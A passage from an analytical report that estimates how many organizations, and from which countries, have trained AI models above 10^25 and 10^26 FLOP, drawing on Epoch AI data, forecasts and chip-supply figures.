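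DeepSeek is almost exactly at the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Its model card for V4 (DeepSeek, 2026) gives 49 billion active parameters but no training compute. The technical report, *Towards Highly Efficient Million-Token Context Intelligence* (2026), gives more than 32 trillion training tokens, and *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, a page of technical notes on the model, gives 33 trillion. With 49 billion active parameters, pretraining would reach 10^25 FLOP at 34 trillion tokens.

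That calculation covers only pretraining. If reinforcement learning and other later training added 3% to 6% to the pretraining compute, the total for V4-Pro would be above the threshold. Recent reasoning models often use more than that for later training, and V4 has three reasoning modes. DeepSeek has therefore probably crossed 10^25 FLOP, but the margin is smaller than the error in the formula, and only a figure from DeepSeek could confirm it.

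Alibaba Cloud has disclosed that Qwen3-Max has more than one trillion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens. Its training compute exceeded 10^25 FLOP if more than about 46 billion of those parameters are active. The same active share as Kimi K2 would mean 32 billion active parameters and 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP, while DeepSeek-V3's share would mean 55 billion and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Both are plausible, so we can't tell from Qwen3-Max whether Alibaba crossed the threshold in 2025.

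The case that Alibaba crossed 10^25 FLOP is much stronger for Qwen3.8-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters. Several outlets have reported that 95 billion of them are active, although noze's *Qwen3.8-Max* notes that Alibaba had not disclosed the number and treats it as a third-party estimate. If the estimate is right, Alibaba would have needed only 17.5 trillion training tokens to cross, less than half of the 36 trillion it used for Qwen3-Max. Even if the estimate is too high, Qwen3.8-Max would need less than 2% of its parameters active to cross with 36 trillion tokens, compared with about 3% active in DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

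Moonshot has disclosed the least. It announced Kimi K3 on its product site, Kimi, as the first open model with 2.8 trillion parameters. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Moonshot gave neither the number of active parameters nor details of the training data at launch. Moonshot did say that K3 has a sparser mixture-of-experts design, so the share of active parameters is probably below K2's 3.2%. If Moonshot used 33 trillion training tokens, as DeepSeek did, a share of 1.8% would be enough to cross 10^25 FLOP.

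Moonshot also said that it trained K3 about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor. This measures how much the model improves for a given amount of compute, so it doesn't show how much compute Moonshot used. K3 is so much larger than K2 that its training compute seems likely to have exceeded 10^25 FLOP, but this is a guess based on the model's size.

Adding DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot brings the cumulative count to 15 in 2026. The tally excludes Microsoft, Amazon and Xiaomi because it has no estimates for their 2026 models. The largest Microsoft model in *Compute-intensive models* is Phi-4, at below 10^24 FLOP, and Amazon's Nova Pro is listed at no more than about 6 × 10^24, but both figures are from early 2025 or before. Any of the three companies could have crossed 10^25 FLOP since then. A new large model from Mistral would make the company active again but wouldn't raise the cumulative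 count, which has included Mistral since 2024.

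## How many organizations have trained models above 10^26 FLOP?

Published estimates put two organizations above 10^26 FLOP. xAI crossed the threshold in February 2025 with Grok-3, and Anthropic may have crossed it that May with Claude Opus 4. The total will likely be five by the end of 2026. No published estimate puts OpenAI, Google or Meta above the threshold, but a run of that size is probable for each given its chips and spending. Meta is the least certain of the three.

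The counts of two and five organizations differ mostly because data is missing. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP stops in mid-2025, and nobody seems to have published a reliable compute figure for any 2026 flagship model from these five companies. In Epoch AI's 2026 summary, the largest known training run was still Grok 4, from July 2025.

### xAI's two runs

Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3 was trained with 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, based on the training time, the hardware available to xAI, and public statements from the company and Elon Musk. A rough check gives a similar number. xAI had the first 100,000 H100s of its Memphis cluster running by early September 2024 and finished pretraining by January 2025, about four months later. At 40% utilization, those GPUs would perform 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP a day, or 4.1 × 10^26 in 120 days.

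xAI's own comparisons allow a lower figure. The 15-fold increase over Grok-2 is Musk's number, but another member of the team said 10 times. With Grok-2 somewhere above GPT-4, the smaller multiple would put Grok-3 at 2 × 10^26 or a little more. That is still twice the threshold. The exact total is uncertain, but the crossing is about as secure as any outside estimate can make it.

The figure for Grok 4 is much less certain. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 246 million H100-hours, or about 100 days on 100,000 chips. It based this on what was known about Grok-3's training and an assumption about how much xAI had scaled it up, and it warns that xAI's statements are often vague. To produce 5 × 10^26 FLOP in that time, the chips would have to run at 57% of their peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic. That would be very high for a large run, but the same speed is 29% of the peak in 8-bit arithmetic,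 which is ordinary.

Reinforcement learning makes such a total harder to reach, because chips do less arithmetic per hour during that phase. Palazzolo reports in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that xAI said it used 10 times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok-3. If this phase took half of the chip time, and utilization was in the ranges Epoch AI assumed for MiniMax and Z.ai (15% to 35% for pretraining, 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning), Grok 4's total would be between 0.9 and 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP, less than half of the usual figure. Transformer mentions suggestions that xAI had completed a run of 10^27 FLOP, but calls them dubious. None of this affects the count of organizations, because xAI had already passed 10^26 FLOP with Grok-3.

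### Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.5

Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Claude Opus 4 is 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP (range 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26), based on its estimates for Anthropic's smaller models. The midpoint of that range on a logarithmic scale is 10^26, so the range alone makes it about as likely as not that Opus 4 crossed the threshold. Epoch AI may have chosen a figure above the midpoint because it thinks Opus 4 could be comparable to "next-generation" models such as Grok-3 and GPT-4.5.

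GPT-4.5 is hard to use as a comparison because its listed figure, 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, is probably too low. An estimate based on Epoch AI's hardware figures is about 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP, and it falls below 10^26 only if OpenAI's chip count, run length and utilization were all near the bottom of their plausible ranges.

Other evidence also favors the higher figure:

- Epoch AI's range for the number of chips relies partly on satellite images of one Microsoft site. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on the model, quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, explaining that the compute "was not available as part of one cluster". OpenAI may therefore have used chips at other sites too.
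- OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens for GPT-4.5, 15 times the price of GPT-4o. Prices depend on more than size, but a gap that wide suggests a much larger model.
- In a newsletter about GPT-5, Epoch AI used $200 million as an illustrative cost for pretraining GPT-4.5, and a footnote suggests that the real cost was closer to the $500 million or so for Grok 4. At recent rental prices, $200 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP.

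Kumar and Manning also counted two public models above 10^26 FLOP in April 2025, citing Epoch AI's data. Anthropic didn't release Claude Opus 4 until May, so the other model besides Grok-3 was probably GPT-4.5. If so, Epoch AI later lowered its estimate for GPT-4.5.

The evidence that OpenAI crossed 10^26 FLOP in early 2025 is therefore stronger than the evidence that Anthropic crossed it in May, even though only Anthropic has a listed figure above the threshold.

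### Why newer models need not be larger

GPT-5 came out in August 2025, six months after GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI thinks it used less training compute. A later Epoch AI estimate puts it at 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP. This is slightly more than the 6.4 × 10^25 listed for GPT-4.5, so one of the three claims must be wrong, most likely the GPT-4.5 figure. If the GPT-5 estimate is right, OpenAI's main model went back below 10^26 in the second half of 2025.

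According to Epoch AI, by late 2024 tripling post-training compute improved a model at least as much as tripling pretraining compute, and cost far less. That explains OpenAI's interest in post-training, but OpenAI could have applied the same techniques to GPT-4.5 and produced a larger, better-trained model.

Epoch AI thinks OpenAI didn't do this because it lacked time. Post-training takes many experiments and specially made data, and the experiments take longer and cost more on a larger model. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and people had expected a GPT-5 since late 2023. OpenAI seems to have scaled post-training as far as it could on a smaller model and released the result. A smaller model is also cheaper to run for customers, though Epoch AI isn't sure how much that mattered.

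This argument is an inference from outside OpenAI, but it fits what is known about the company's budget. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research and training compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. OpenAI probably used more total compute, including experiments, to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5's final training run was smaller.

Chip supply was a second constraint. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. A pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP, which would have continued the pattern of earlier GPT generations, would have needed at least 200,000 of them, and probably more, for about three months. By one estimate, 44% of OpenAI's compute went to serving customers, so a run that size would have taken most of what remained for research. Josh You didn't expect a pretraining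 run of 10^27 FLOP before 2027.

Epoch AI noted in September 2025 that most state-of-the-art models since GPT-4 had used less than about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, or three times GPT-4's compute. A developer could therefore have one of the best models in the world without being in the 10^26 count. At 10^25 this happened mainly to Chinese developers with sparse models, but at 10^26 it could happen to any leading American company.

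### The 2026 models

Epoch AI predicted that the lull would be temporary and that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 without a FLOP figure, but its president, Greg Brockman, called the model's training the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs (PC Gamer, *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive said they were Blackwell GPUs, which are faster than the H100.

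Even at the H100's speed, 100,000 chips would reach 10^26 FLOP in 29 days at 40% utilization. At 10%, which would be low even for reinforcement learning, they would take 117 days. OpenAI hasn't said how long the run lasted, but it seems unlikely to have gathered that many chips for a run too short to cross the threshold. This run and GPT-4.5 make it safe to include OpenAI in the likely count.

Spending is the best additional evidence that Anthropic has trained a model above 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million at recent prices, which is less than 2% of that quarter's spending. Most of the money presumably went to serving customers and to experiments, but a company with this budget would have had to deliberately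 avoid large runs to stay below 10^26. This is a stronger reason to count Anthropic than the doubtful figure for Opus 4.

The largest Google model with a compute estimate is still Gemini 1.0 Ultra, released in December 2023, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Google would have needed only to double that over the following three years to reach 10^26. It also has an unusually large supply of chips because it designs its own, called TPUs, with the chipmaker Broadcom. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. Not all of them were for Google, but using 10^26 FLOP in a 90-day training run at 40% utilization takes the equivalent of about 33,000 H100s, under 2% of that shipment.

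Meta is the hardest organization to classify. Llama 4 Behemoth is listed at 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so Meta also needed only to double its largest known run. Epoch AI's analysis of who uses the world's AI chips places Meta's AI laboratory among the five best-resourced frontier developers, along with OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google. But according to Epoch AI, Behemoth didn't clearly outperform the best competing models, which gave Meta a reason to try something other than a larger run. A Meta run above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2026 seems somewhat more likely than not, but counting only the organizations with firmer evidence gives four.

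xAI was still training large models in 2026, under the name SpaceXAI after its acquisition by SpaceX. SiliconANGLE reports that Grok 4.6, from August 2026, came partly from training the previous model for longer. Its total compute must therefore be higher than its predecessor's, but SpaceXAI has given no figure for either.

| Organization | Model | Date | Estimate (FLOP) | Evidence | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
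| xAI | Grok-3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Chips, training time, company statements | Minimum and likely |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26, speculative | Comparison with smaller models; later spending | Minimum and likely |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | Listed at 6.4 × 10^25; about 2.6 × 10^26 from hardware | Chips and training time; GPT-6 Astra's chip count | Likely |
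| Google | Unknown | By 2026 | None | Chip supply; earlier run at half the threshold | Likely |
| Meta | Unknown | By 2026 | None | Chip supply; earlier run at half the threshold | Likely, least certain |

The minimum count includes only organizations with a published estimate above 10^26 FLOP. The true number could be lower, because the figure for Opus 4 could be wrong.

Other developers seem to be well below 10^26 FLOP. Training compute for DeepSeek-V4-Pro is right at 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold. If Qwen3.8-Max has 95 billion active parameters and Alibaba trained it on as many tokens as Qwen3-Max, its pretraining took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Microsoft and Amazon certainly have enough chips, but nothing public suggests that either has trained its own model at this scale.

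| Year | Cumulative, published estimates | Cumulative, likely | Active, published estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 to 2024 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 | 2 | 3 or 4 | 2 |
| 2026 | 2 | 5 | 0 |

The zero in the last row means only that no 2026 model has a published estimate above the threshold. The real number of active developers is higher.

Organizations have crossed 10^26 FLOP more slowly than they crossed 10^25. Seven organizations, including OpenAI, announced a model above 10^25 in the year after GPT-4. Only two to four seem to have announced one above 10^26 in the year after Grok-3, although chips had become much easier to get. Lee calculated in December 2025 that the largest data center could do more than 20 GPT-4-sized training runs in a month. At that rate, the whole data center would complete 10^26 FLOP in about a week.

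### Forecasts against the record

Epoch AI was one of two groups that published forecasts of large models in the spring of 2025, just after Grok-3's release. It projected 10 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. For the start of 2027, its conservative scenario gave about 10 models and its aggressive scenario about 80.

Epoch AI first projects the size of each year's largest training run from the money invested in the cluster, the performance that each dollar buys and the length of the run, which together grow by 4.6 times a year in the median scenario. It then estimates how many notable models will come out and assigns each a size relative to the largest run, using the distribution of sizes from 2010 to 2024. Finally, it counts the models above the threshold. It doesn't separately count a model made by further training an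 existing one, so DeepSeek-V3 and R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on it, count as one model.

By the start of 2026, three models had published training compute estimates above 10^26 FLOP: Grok-3, Claude Opus 4 and Grok 4. Including GPT-4.5 would make four. Epoch AI's rule might reduce the count by one if xAI built Grok 4 on the same pretrained model as Grok-3. At most four of the projected 10 models are therefore on record. Some other 2025 models from Google and Anthropic may belong on the list, but nobody can say which.

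The median projection of 30 models by the start of 2027 now looks too high as well. Reaching it from four would take 26 more models in 2026, or more than five large new training runs from each of the five likely developers. Reaching the conservative scenario of 10 would take only six more, which is quite plausible. The true number is probably closer to 10 than to 30, though the published estimates are too sparse to confirm either projection.

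The likely reason is that the largest training run stopped keeping up with its earlier growth rate. Starting from GPT-4's 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP in March 2023, growth of 4.6 times a year leads to about 4 × 10^26 in February 2025, which Grok-3 matched almost exactly. By September 2026 the same trend would have reached 4.4 × 10^27, about nine times the estimate for Grok 4. GPT-6 Astra or another model with undisclosed compute may have closed some of that gap.

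Epoch AI's conservative scenario includes a stall, but for a different reason. It assumes that investment levels off after disappointing progress and that only one or two developers keep paying for the largest clusters. Investment didn't level off. Anthropic's compute spending has been growing fourfold a year, and it has paid for experiments, reinforcement learning and serving customers as well as final training runs. The scenario's count may still turn out about right, even though its assumption about investment was wrong.

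Kumar and Manning's forecast starts from total compute instead. They project that the compute used for all AI work will grow by about 4.1 times a year, a weighted average of a detailed 3.4x forecast and the 6.3x growth seen in Epoch AI's data. They assign 40% of this compute to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the two years after that, then divide it among models of different sizes. In past years, the models in each tenfold size range together received roughly 8 to 13 times as much compute as those in the range below. Because each model also used about ten times as much compute, each range contained about the same number of models.

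They projected 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165, and 45 to 148 above 10^26, with a median of 81. If growth is steady between 2027 and 2030, Epoch AI's median projection implies roughly 120 models above 10^26 by the same date, which is within the first projection's range but well above its median.

It is too early to judge Kumar and Manning's forecast for the end of 2028, but the pace it requires can be compared with recent growth. Epoch AI's list reached 33 models above 10^25 FLOP in a little over two years, or about 15 a year. Reaching the forecast's low end of 103 would require 20 a year from mid-2025, a modest acceleration, while the median of 165 would require about 38. At 10^26 FLOP, even the low end of 45 would require about 14 new models a year from 2026, compared with three or four in 2025. The data behind the forecast may partly explain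 this gap. Kumar and Manning fitted their model to data from 2017 to 2023 and left out 2024 as incomplete, so the model does not reflect the shift toward reinforcement learning.

Neither forecast estimates how many organizations will be above a threshold. Both methods generate a set of model sizes without assigning the models to developers, so 30 models could come from three companies or from 30. Developers appear only in the reasoning behind some of the inputs. For example, Kumar and Manning vary the share of each year's training compute that goes to the largest run from 5% to 50%. They note that a share of 50% allows at most two developers at that scale, while 5% allows at most 20. The actual number would be lower if any developer trained more than one model of that size.

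Probably five organizations have trained models above 10^26 FLOP. A rough estimate based on the 10^25 data is more than twice as high. Twelve organizations account for the 33 models above 10^25, and at the same ratio, Epoch AI's figure of 30 models above 10^26 would imply about 11 organizations. Even if the number of models did reach 30, this estimate would probably be too high, because a run at 10^26 costs ten times as much as one at 10^25 and the few companies that can afford one release new models often.

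## Which countries are these organizations in?

Most of these organizations are American or Chinese, and the American share is largest at the highest thresholds. By the end of 2023, more Chinese than American organizations had listed models above 10^24 FLOP. At 10^25 FLOP, the United States led by 7 to 3 in mid-2025 and probably leads by 7 to 6 now. There is no public evidence that any organization outside the United States has passed 10^26 FLOP.

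The table below gives cumulative counts of organizations by country, using the lists and corrections from the previous three sections. Each organization counts toward the country where it is headquartered, and Google and DeepMind count as one American organization.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Date | United States | China | Elsewhere | Total (own tally) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | End of 2022 | 7 | 4 | South Korea 1, Israel 1, multinational 1 | 14 |
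| 10^24 | End of 2023 | 6 | 8 | South Korea 2, United Arab Emirates 1 | 17 |
| 10^25 | Mid-2025 | 7 | 3 | France 1, Saudi Arabia 1 | 12 |
| 10^25 | Late 2026, probable | 7 | 6 | France 1, Saudi Arabia 1 | 15 |
| 10^26 | Late 2026, published estimates | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 10^26 | Late 2026, likely | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Hugging Face counts as American here because its headquarters are in New York, although its founders are French. The multinational entry is BigScience, a research collaboration that included Hugging Face.

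China's lead at 10^24 depends on some weak estimates. The compute figures for SenseTime and Mianbi are guesses based on typical ratios, and Peng Cheng Laboratory is counted only because it partnered with Baidu on a model 4% above the threshold. Without those three, the United States would lead by 6 to 5. The newcomers of 2024 came from more countries, including Meta and Apple from the United States; Zhipu AI, DeepSeek, ByteDance and China Telecom from China; Mistral from France; and Aramco from Saudi Arabia.

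American organizations were the first to train models above the 10^25 threshold, and Chinese ones followed. Zhipu AI, a Chinese company, crossed it ten months after OpenAI. The most recent American organization to cross was xAI, in August 2024. ByteDance and Huawei have crossed since then, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot probably have too, which would make the five latest newcomers all Chinese.

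American developers account for 58% of the organizations but 79% of the models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models above 10^25 FLOP. They produced 26 of the 33 models, Chinese developers four, Mistral two and Aramco one. Epoch AI also named the video generator Kling among 22 other models that it couldn't rule out being above the threshold. If Kling is above it, its developer, Kuaishou, would add another Chinese organization to the count.

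The highest estimate on that list for a model from outside the United States is 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, for Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus. That estimate is based on the model's test scores and is about a third of 10^26. Newer Chinese models don't seem to be much closer to 10^26. If Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max really has 95 billion active parameters, Alibaba would have needed about 175 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26, almost five times as many as it used for Qwen3-Max.

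### Models above 10^23 FLOP

Published country figures at the 10^23 threshold are for models rather than organizations. In April 2024, Rahman and colleagues listed 81 models and attributed 43 to the United States, 19 to China, 6 to the United Kingdom and 10 to other single countries. The remaining three had developers from more than one country.

A later Epoch AI chart, which runs to September 2025, has 453 models with known or estimated compute above 10^23, compared with 324 in May 2025. The chart stacks the country groups, so each figure below is the difference between one running total and the next. The chart's lines are slightly smoothed, and any figure could be off by a model or so.

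| Date | China | United States | Multinational | Other single countries | United Kingdom | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 | 4 | 12 | 15 | 8 | 5 | 44 |
| End of 2023 | 49 | 50 | 27 | 31 | 6 | 163 |
| End of 2024 | 107 | 109 | 52 | 52 | 9 | 329 |
| September 2025 | 169 | 151 | 63 | 61 | 9 | 453 |

Chinese developers went from 4 models to 49 in 2023. China and the United States stayed about level through 2024, and then China pulled ahead, with about 62 new models in a little over eight months of 2025 compared with 42 from the United States.

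The newer chart has about 200 models for the end of March 2024, when the 81-model dataset closed, including 65 Chinese and 64 American models. The Chinese count had more than tripled from the older dataset, while the American count had grown by half, so Epoch AI must have added many Chinese models later. The American majority found in April 2024 was therefore partly a result of which models the researchers had identified by then.

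Labeling Google's models as multinational also lowers the American figure. The second model on the chart dates from late January 2020, when Google's Meena came out, and appears to be in the multinational group. By the end of 2022 the chart has more multinational models than American ones, which makes sense only if many of the multinational models are Google's. China's lead in September 2025 was 18 models. Counting only models above 10^24, Google had 11 by March 2025, so moving all of its models to the American column could easily close much or all of that gap.

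The caption of the Epoch AI chart doesn't match its data. It gives the United States over half of the models and China a quarter, in nearly the same words as the April 2024 report, so those shares are probably left over from that report. The caption also gives the United Kingdom 42 models, but the data show about 9. The higher number would make sense if the caption also credited Google DeepMind's models to the United Kingdom. The data are a better source to quote than the caption.

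*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply chains and industrial policy, also uses Epoch AI's data and covers all of 2025. It counts 164 "frontier" models released that year, 79 by Chinese organizations and 68 by American ones. That total is too high for Epoch AI's own frontier subset, which includes only models in the top 5 or 10 by compute at release. It is about what the list of models above 10^23 would give, since the chart had added about 124 models by early September.

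The same study measures concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which sums the squares of the percentage shares and reaches 10,000 when one party has everything. For developers in 2025 the index was around 490, about what 20 developers with equal shares would give. For countries it rose from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026, above the 5,000 that two countries with equal shares would give. The 2026 value is provisional because it covers only 23 models released through July.

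### How the rules move the numbers

The country figures depend heavily on the rules for assigning countries. For example, Google DeepMind has large offices in London and California, and *Compute-intensive models* tags its Gemini 1.0 Ultra with the United States, the United Kingdom and "Multinational".

| Rule | Used in | Credit for Gemini 1.0 Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| Every country where a developer is based | Our World in Data's chart | United States and United Kingdom |
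| One group per model | Epoch AI's chart | Multinational |
| Headquarters of the parent company | The counts of organizations above | United States |
| Equal shares of the compute | Poleg's chart | Half each, or 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP |

In *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, Poleg divides the compute of each of Epoch AI's notable models equally among the countries involved. He then totals compute by country instead of counting models, and finds that the United States and China have nearly all of it. This avoids counting a model's compute twice, but it gives odd results when applied to thresholds. Half of Gemini 1.0 Ultra's compute is still above 10^25, while half of Gemini 1.5 Pro's is below it, even though the full model used 1.6 × 10^25.

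Under Our World in Data's rule, one model can count for several countries, so the country figures can add up to more than the number of models. The description of the rule isn't entirely clear either. In September 2026 the chart page referred to the location of the "primary organization", but according to its processing notes a single model can count for several countries.

The United Kingdom's count depends mostly on how DeepMind is classified. Rahman and colleagues treated it as British until it merged with Google Brain in April 2023, and as multinational afterwards. All the solely British models in their dataset came from DeepMind, and Google DeepMind had made two multinational ones by the time they wrote. British developers have added only about four models to Epoch AI's chart since the end of 2022, and none between late 2024 and September 2025. DeepMind kept training large models after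 the merger, but they were no longer counted as British.

Britain has no organization at 10^25 or above under the parent-company rule, but it has had models at that level since December 2023 under the every-country rule. Both rules are defensible, though only the first fits a count of independent developers.

Our World in Data's chart lists Hong Kong separately from mainland China. SenseTime was founded in Hong Kong but does most of its business on the mainland. Listing it under Hong Kong would reduce China's count at 10^24 in 2023 from eight organizations to seven. It is also unclear where to count Hong Kong universities that work on a mainland company's model.

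Epoch AI says it counts an international organization under the country where it is headquartered, and warns that this may understate the contribution of countries that have produced few large models. For example, a company headquartered in California does not count toward the Canadian or Swiss total even if it has a research office in Toronto or Zurich.

### When other countries first appear

Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country* (2025) listed 20 places in August 2026, counting Hong Kong separately. The April 2024 dataset covered 18 countries. The number of models grew several times over between those dates, so nearly all the growth was in countries already on the list.

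The table shows the earliest organization from each country in the lists behind the earlier tallies. Epoch AI may have added earlier ones since.

| Country | First above 10^23 | Year | Later crossings or caveats |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | DeepMind | 2017, or 2019 in revised data | Multinational since 2023 |
| United States | Google, OpenAI | 2020 | 10^25 in 2023, 10^26 in 2025 |
| China | Baidu, Inspur, Peng Cheng Laboratory | 2021 | 10^25 in January 2024 (Zhipu AI) |
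| South Korea | Naver | 2021 | 10^24 in 2023 (KT), or 2021 if LG's estimate holds |
| Israel | AI21 Labs | 2021 | |
| France | BigScience, with Hugging Face | 2022 | 10^25 in February 2024 (Mistral) |
| Canada | McGill University, Mila | 2022 | Partners on a chatbot built on a Meta model |
| United Arab Emirates | Technology Innovation Institute | 2023 | 10^24 in the same year |
| Saudi Arabia | Saudi Aramco | 2024 | 10^25 on the company's own figures |
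| Singapore | AI Singapore | 2024 | Its own training was below 10^23 |

Epoch AI's chart gives some support to the revised British date. The first model on it is British and dates from about the end of October 2019, when DeepMind published its StarCraft program AlphaStar in *Nature*. That fits the explanation that the two AlphaGo systems of 2017 have dropped off the list.

France's first entry is harder to date because BigScience trained its language model BLOOM on a French public supercomputer in 2022, but researchers from many countries took part. Mistral is the first clearly French company in the lists. It is also the only organization from the European Union on the mid-2025 list above 10^25, the threshold used in the EU's AI Act.

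Japan is on Our World in Data's list, but the chart doesn't name developers. A likely candidate is Preferred Elements, a Tokyo company that trained the language model PLaMo-100B from scratch in 2024. The model has 100 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, so the usual formula gives a training compute of 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is above the two lower thresholds.

The other places on the list are Australia, Bulgaria, Finland, Germany, Poland, Russia, Switzerland and Ukraine. A country can be listed without having a developer with a large cluster, because universities also count if they helped with another organization's model or fine-tuned a downloadable one. The Canadian and Singaporean entries above include such universities.

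Single-country models from outside the United States, China and the United Kingdom fell from 19% of Epoch AI's total at the end of 2023 to 13% in September 2025, although their number almost doubled from 31 to 61.

### Why the AI Index gives a different ranking

Newspapers most often quote country figures from Stanford's AI Index, which counts notable models year by year and puts the United States well ahead.

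| Year of release | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 61 | 15 |
| 2024 | 40 | 15 |
| 2025 | 50 | 30 |

The 2023 and 2024 figures are from a summary by Fudan University, and the 2025 figures are from The Next Web (2026). For 2025, *What the 2026 AI Index Reveals About the Global AI Landscape* (Data Party THU) lists 31 models for China instead of 30, five for South Korea, and one each for Canada, France and the United Kingdom.

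By this measure, the United States released more models than China in 2025, but *Artificial Intelligence* reports that China released more. Both counts use Epoch AI's database but include different models from it.

Cost explains part of the difference. Epoch AI counts a model as notable on cost only if it took more than $1 million to develop, which buys roughly 7 × 10^23 FLOP at recent prices. A Chinese model trained with 5 × 10^23 FLOP is in the large-scale list automatically, but it is in the notable list only if it meets another criterion, such as citations or number of users. In 2023 Chinese developers added about 45 models to the chart of models above 10^23 FLOP, but the AI Index listed only 15 notable Chinese models that year.

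A notable model can also be small or have no compute estimate. According to AlgeriaTech News, developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and they disclose the least about the most capable models. South Korea ranks third with five notable models but has no organization in the counts at 10^25.

Stanford's researchers credit Britain with only one notable model in 2025, while Google released 12, so they evidently count most or all of Google DeepMind's work as American. By this count, Google, OpenAI (19 models) and Anthropic (7) made 38 of the 50 American models. China's total was also concentrated, with 11 of its 30 models from Alibaba.

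Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) summarizes this as a continuing American lead in "top-tier" models. That fairly describes the notable list, but it gives little information about how many organizations in either country can train at a given scale, so the Index and the threshold counts can both be right.

### Why China's share falls at higher thresholds

China leads or ties at 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP, is close behind in number of organizations at 10^25, and has none at 10^26. This seems to be mostly because Chinese developers disclose more, use compute more efficiently, and have far fewer chips.

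Differences in disclosure raise China's share of the count, mainly at the lower thresholds. Rahman and colleagues found that 12 of the 19 Chinese models in the April 2024 dataset were downloadable (63%), compared with 26 of the 62 others (42%). Outsiders can more easily estimate the compute of a downloadable model, and many American models of the same size are closed and have no estimate. A smaller model that a leading American company offers only through its own service may well be above 10^23 but missing from the count.

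The effect doesn't hold for every Chinese company. Moonshot's early models have no compute figures, and ByteDance's place above 10^25 depends on a post on an investors' forum. Epoch AI reviewed seven companies in full because they had enough hardware for large-scale training, and ByteDance was the only Chinese one. That makes it the most obvious candidate if a Chinese developer has passed 10^26 without announcing it.

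Efficient training reduces the number of Chinese organizations above 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3 used only a third of that compute, and Moonshot and Alibaba also used sparse designs that kept their compute down. All three had enough chips for a larger run. Training with 10^25 FLOP takes about 3,300 H100s running for 90 days at 40% utilization.

Despite this, Chinese models have stayed fairly close to the best American ones. On Epoch AI's capability score, which combines many test results, they have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. The gap in compute has grown much wider. China reached 10^25 ten months after the United States, and more than 20 months after Grok-3, no Chinese model has a published estimate above 10^26. Chinese models are also widely used. *Artificial Intelligence* reports that Chinese open-weight models drew about 66% of activity in July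 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many developers' models. OpenRouter is only one platform, and its users are probably unusually willing to switch models to save money.

Chip supply matters most at the 10^26 threshold. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute installed since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including Chinese-made chips. US export controls restrict sales of the best chips to China, and Chinese production hasn't made up for the shortfall. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% in 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of the largest American data center.

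Smuggling has made up some of the shortfall. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally through 2025. Trade records also provide evidence of smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

Still, China had enough compute in total for a training run above 10^26 FLOP. The median estimate of smuggled compute is 660,000 H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI describes as roughly a third of China's compute, so the country had about 2 million. A 90-day run at the threshold needs about 33,000, or less than 2% of that total. A large Chinese company could probably gather that many if it made the run a priority.

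Whether a Chinese company would train a model with 10^26 FLOP is harder to say. China's chips are spread over many companies, which also need them for experiments and for serving customers. Money is tighter as well. By Epoch AI's estimate, China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI. A run at 10^26 would cost about as much as MiniMax spent on all its research computing in a year. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent could pay for such a run from their other businesses, so they are more likely to be limited by chips, or by a judgment that a sparser model is a better use of them.

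## How far could the counts be wrong?

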